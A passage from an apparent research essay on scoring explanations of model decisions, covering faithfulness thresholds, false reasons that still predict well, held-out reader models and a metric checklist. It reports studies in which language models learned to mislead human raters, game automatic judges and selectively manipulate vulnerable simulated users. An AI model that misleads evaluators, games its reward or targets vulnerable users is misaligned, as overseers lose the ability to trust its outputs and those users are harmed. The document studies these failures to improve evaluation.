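Changing the weights doesn't help much. The invented sentence ranks first until faithfulness makes up 53% of the blend, and the bar chart ranks first only between 53% and 57%. Above that, the full table ranks first, although readers take in only a quarter of it. Multiplying the scores would put the bar chart first here, but the invented sentence would rank first again if its faithfulness were 0.40.

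The attention-weighted score for a list of reasons avoids this problem. An invented reason has no measured effect on the model, so it adds nothing to the score, however many people read it.

With a threshold, an explanation must reach a minimum faithfulness before its uptake is compared with that of others. The invented sentence falls below the minimum, and the bar chart ranks first. Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to recommending this when they call usefulness to the reader a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. But they only argue the point, and nobody seems to have tested whether thresholds pick better explanations than blended scores do.

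Whether an explanation passes depends on the threshold, and at 0.80 the bar chart would fail too. The bank should therefore set the threshold before it sees the results. It could plant known shortcuts in a few test models and find a threshold that usually separates true explanations from false ones. Because faithfulness tests often disagree, an explanation should have to pass more than one. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence.

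A threshold also treats 0.75 and 0.90 as equally good. Publishing the scores in separate columns keeps that difference visible but may leave no overall winner. All of a method's scores have to come from the same version of it. Dembinsky and colleagues found that which training method looked best could depend on the score they used to choose the settings. If a developer tuned one version for faithfulness and another for readability, then reported both in the same row, the row would show a combination of scores that no single version achieved.

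A published comparison should, by default, report the scores in separate columns so that readers can apply their own threshold. Anyone who has to pick one method should set a threshold and then compare reader scores.

### A false reason that predicts well

Even though faithfulness tests are unreliable, readers' predictions should not decide whether an explanation is true, because a false explanation can lead to very good predictions.

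Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone who lives in certain postcodes, but the explanation gives high debt as the reason. In 95% of ordinary files, the applicant either has high debt and lives in one of those postcodes, or neither, so a reader who believes the explanation predicts the model's decision correctly 95% of the time. If people without an explanation are right 70% of the time, the false explanation has a gain of 25 percentage points, compared with 30 for the true one.

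This reader would get every file wrong if the test included only files on which the two disagree, such as those of a high-debt applicant from an accepted postcode or a low-debt applicant from a rejected one.

If a is the share of test files on which the stated reason and the true cause lead to the same decision, then

accuracy with the false reason = a × 100% + (1 − a) × 0%

accuracy with the true reason = 100%

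The difference is 1 − a, the share of files on which the two explanations predict different decisions. A reader score therefore needs cases that distinguish the stated reason from other possible causes, and researchers should report accuracy on those cases separately.

The need is greater with real readers because they make mistakes. If they misapply what they believe one time in ten, they predict correctly on 90% of ordinary files when given the true reason and 86% when given the false one. An experimenter would need roughly 1,000 predictions per group to detect that difference reliably. On the separating files, the figures are 90% and 10%, and ten predictions per group would usually be enough.

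The lender may not have to invent such files, because 1,000 ordinary ones would contain about 50. To find them, it has to guess the true cause. Good candidates are features that usually accompany the stated reason and features that have a large effect when ablated. If it finds too few files, the lender can edit one feature in a file and run the model again, as long as the edited file is still a realistic application. The test should mix these files with ordinary ones, or readers could score well by distrusting every explanation. The test will still miss any rival cause nobody thought of.

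An error rate of 5% applies only to this month's applicants. If the lender starts advertising in a city where high debt isn't correlated with living in a rejected postcode, the overseer's predictions could be wrong much more often.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. One of its experiments generates follow-up questions and keeps those where the stand-in reader's own answer differs from the explained model's. The stand-in can't do well on these questions by giving its own answer, so it has to use the explanation.

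### Training explanations against a reader model

Every reader model is wrong about something, and training against one can produce explanations that score well because of its errors. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest training explanation methods on the decisions of CoAX's simulated readers, but also warn about turning a measure into a target. Because CoAX ignores the effort of adding up many bars, training against it could favour explanations with more bars than people can add up in their heads.

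*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure. A model earned a reward when its critiques covered the points people had made in theirs. It learned to write far too many critiques, which raised the reward but worsened its benchmark results. When the researchers changed the formula and trained for longer, the model started repeating the same critique.

People would probably notice that kind of mistake. The harm is greater when the reader model shares a weakness with people, because a higher score can then mean that more people are misled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such a case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to win approval from an automatic stand-in for human judges, then had people judge the output under a time limit. After the training, people's approval was 6 to 14 percentage points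 higher, but the output was hardly more often correct. On questions about long stories, people accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before the training and 65% to 70% after it. On programming problems, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The automatic judge never saw the story, and the model in training saw an extract too short to answer about 87% of the questions. Training could therefore reward persuasive answers but hardly ever true ones.

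When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two story experiments and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the judge. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment. They still accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They may be more useful as a warning about explanations, because people who rate explanations usually can't see inside the model, much as the automatic judge couldn't see the story. Based on that repair, one remedy may be to reward explanations for something a computer can check, such as whether they lead to correct predictions of the model's output.

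Hase and Potts trained models this way. They put hints into questions and rewarded a chain of thought if it let a stand-in predict how the model would answer without the hint. A plausible chain of thought that left out a decisive hint would have misled the stand-in and lost the reward. On one set of logic questions, the share of hint-changed answers that the stand-in detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

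However, the improvement was narrow. A measure that combines detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. On follow-up questions without hints, the stand-in's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the chain of thought. That may be welcome, but it doesn't make the explanations better. Hase and Potts noticed this because they also tested a stand-in that saw only the answers. Anyone who trains a model together with its explanations should include the same control.

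Their main experiment used one stand-in, apparently for both training and testing, so part of the gain may be specific to that reader. Testing with a held-out reader, one not used in training, can expose such gains. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), AI agents trained with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies were predictable, the training reward rose, but tests with a different simulated user showed that the agents' real ability got worse. Training with a more varied simulated user reduced the problem. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) similarly found that tricks learned against a small judge worked less well on a stronger judge not used in training.

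Held-out machine readers can have the same weaknesses as the training reader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to get high scores from automatic judges, then scored them with a separate, stronger judge. When the training judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores rose towards the maximum while the separate judge's scores eventually fell. When the training judges reasoned first, both sets of scores rose, but the models had learned to write unhelpful answers that the separate judge also overrated. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, overrated one of these models on a public benchmark too.

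The reasoning judges had learned from examples of the separate judge's reasoning. Without that step, the trained models no longer got high marks from the separate judge. A held-out reader should therefore have as little in common with the training reader as possible, and even then a high score doesn't prove that an explanation is good.

Developers also need to test at intervals how well real people predict the model's decisions, on separating files as well as ordinary ones. Each round should use new recruits to rule out practice effects. If the simulated score has risen since the last round but people's accuracy hasn't, training should stop until somebody finds out why.

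The score used for the final check must stay out of training. Developers shouldn't use it to pick the best of twenty versions either, because that also selects explanations that exploit the score's errors.

### Readers who differ

Readers of explanations vary in how they reason, just as searchers vary greatly in patience. In the CoAX study, random guessing was the best fit for 14.2% of participants. Bin Rawshan and colleagues reasonably left them out when comparing strategies, but a metric built only on the remaining participants would model more careful readers than the bank is likely to have.

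A comparison of explanation methods should therefore include several reader models. For the bank, these could represent an impatient reader, a patient one, and one who makes the loan reviewer's mistake. The report should state whether the ranking of the methods stays the same across them.

Researchers can report how closely the rankings from different metrics agree, as is done in search research. *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2015) ranked search engines with nine metrics and listed the agreement between each pair of rankings. With 70 engines on one collection of documents, any two metrics put at least 83% of the pairs of engines in the same order, ignoring ties. With 78 engines on another collection, the lowest figure was 69%. Metrics that mostly agree on one dataset can therefore conflict more often on another, so researchers have to check each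 new comparison. For a handful of explanation methods, one sentence may be enough, such as "The bar chart beats the table for every reader model except the most patient."

Researchers who need a single number can weight each reader model's score by how common that kind of reader is. Bailey and colleagues did this for searchers by asking people how many useful pages they would need for each topic and averaging the metrics over the answers.

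An average can hide harm to a small group, though. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Suppose an explanation method leaves 98% of readers right 90% of the time and the other 2% right only 10% of the time. The average is still 88%, so researchers should report the lowest group score alongside it.

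### A checklist for a published metric

1. Does the score measure faithfulness, uptake or simulatability, and does that suit the purpose?
2. If the metric doesn't mention a reader, how much of the explanation does it assume people read, and what does it assume they take the numbers to mean?
3. Does the faithfulness test prefer the true explanation when researchers know why the model gave its answer?
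4. Does the reader score beat the score with no explanation, and with a dummy that only gives away the label? Is the gain large compared with its variation? Poché and colleagues found gains that were statistically significant but small by that standard.
5. Do the test cases include some on which the stated reason and a likely rival predict different outputs, and is accuracy on those cases reported separately?
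6. Did the researchers check the reader model on new people who resemble the eventual readers, including people who misread the display?
7. Did anyone use the score, or the same reader, to train the explanations or choose their settings? If so, what independent check is there?
8. If the metric blends several scores, are the separate scores available, and could an unfaithful explanation come first?
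9. Does the ranking stay the same under other plausible reader models, and how does the worst-served group do?
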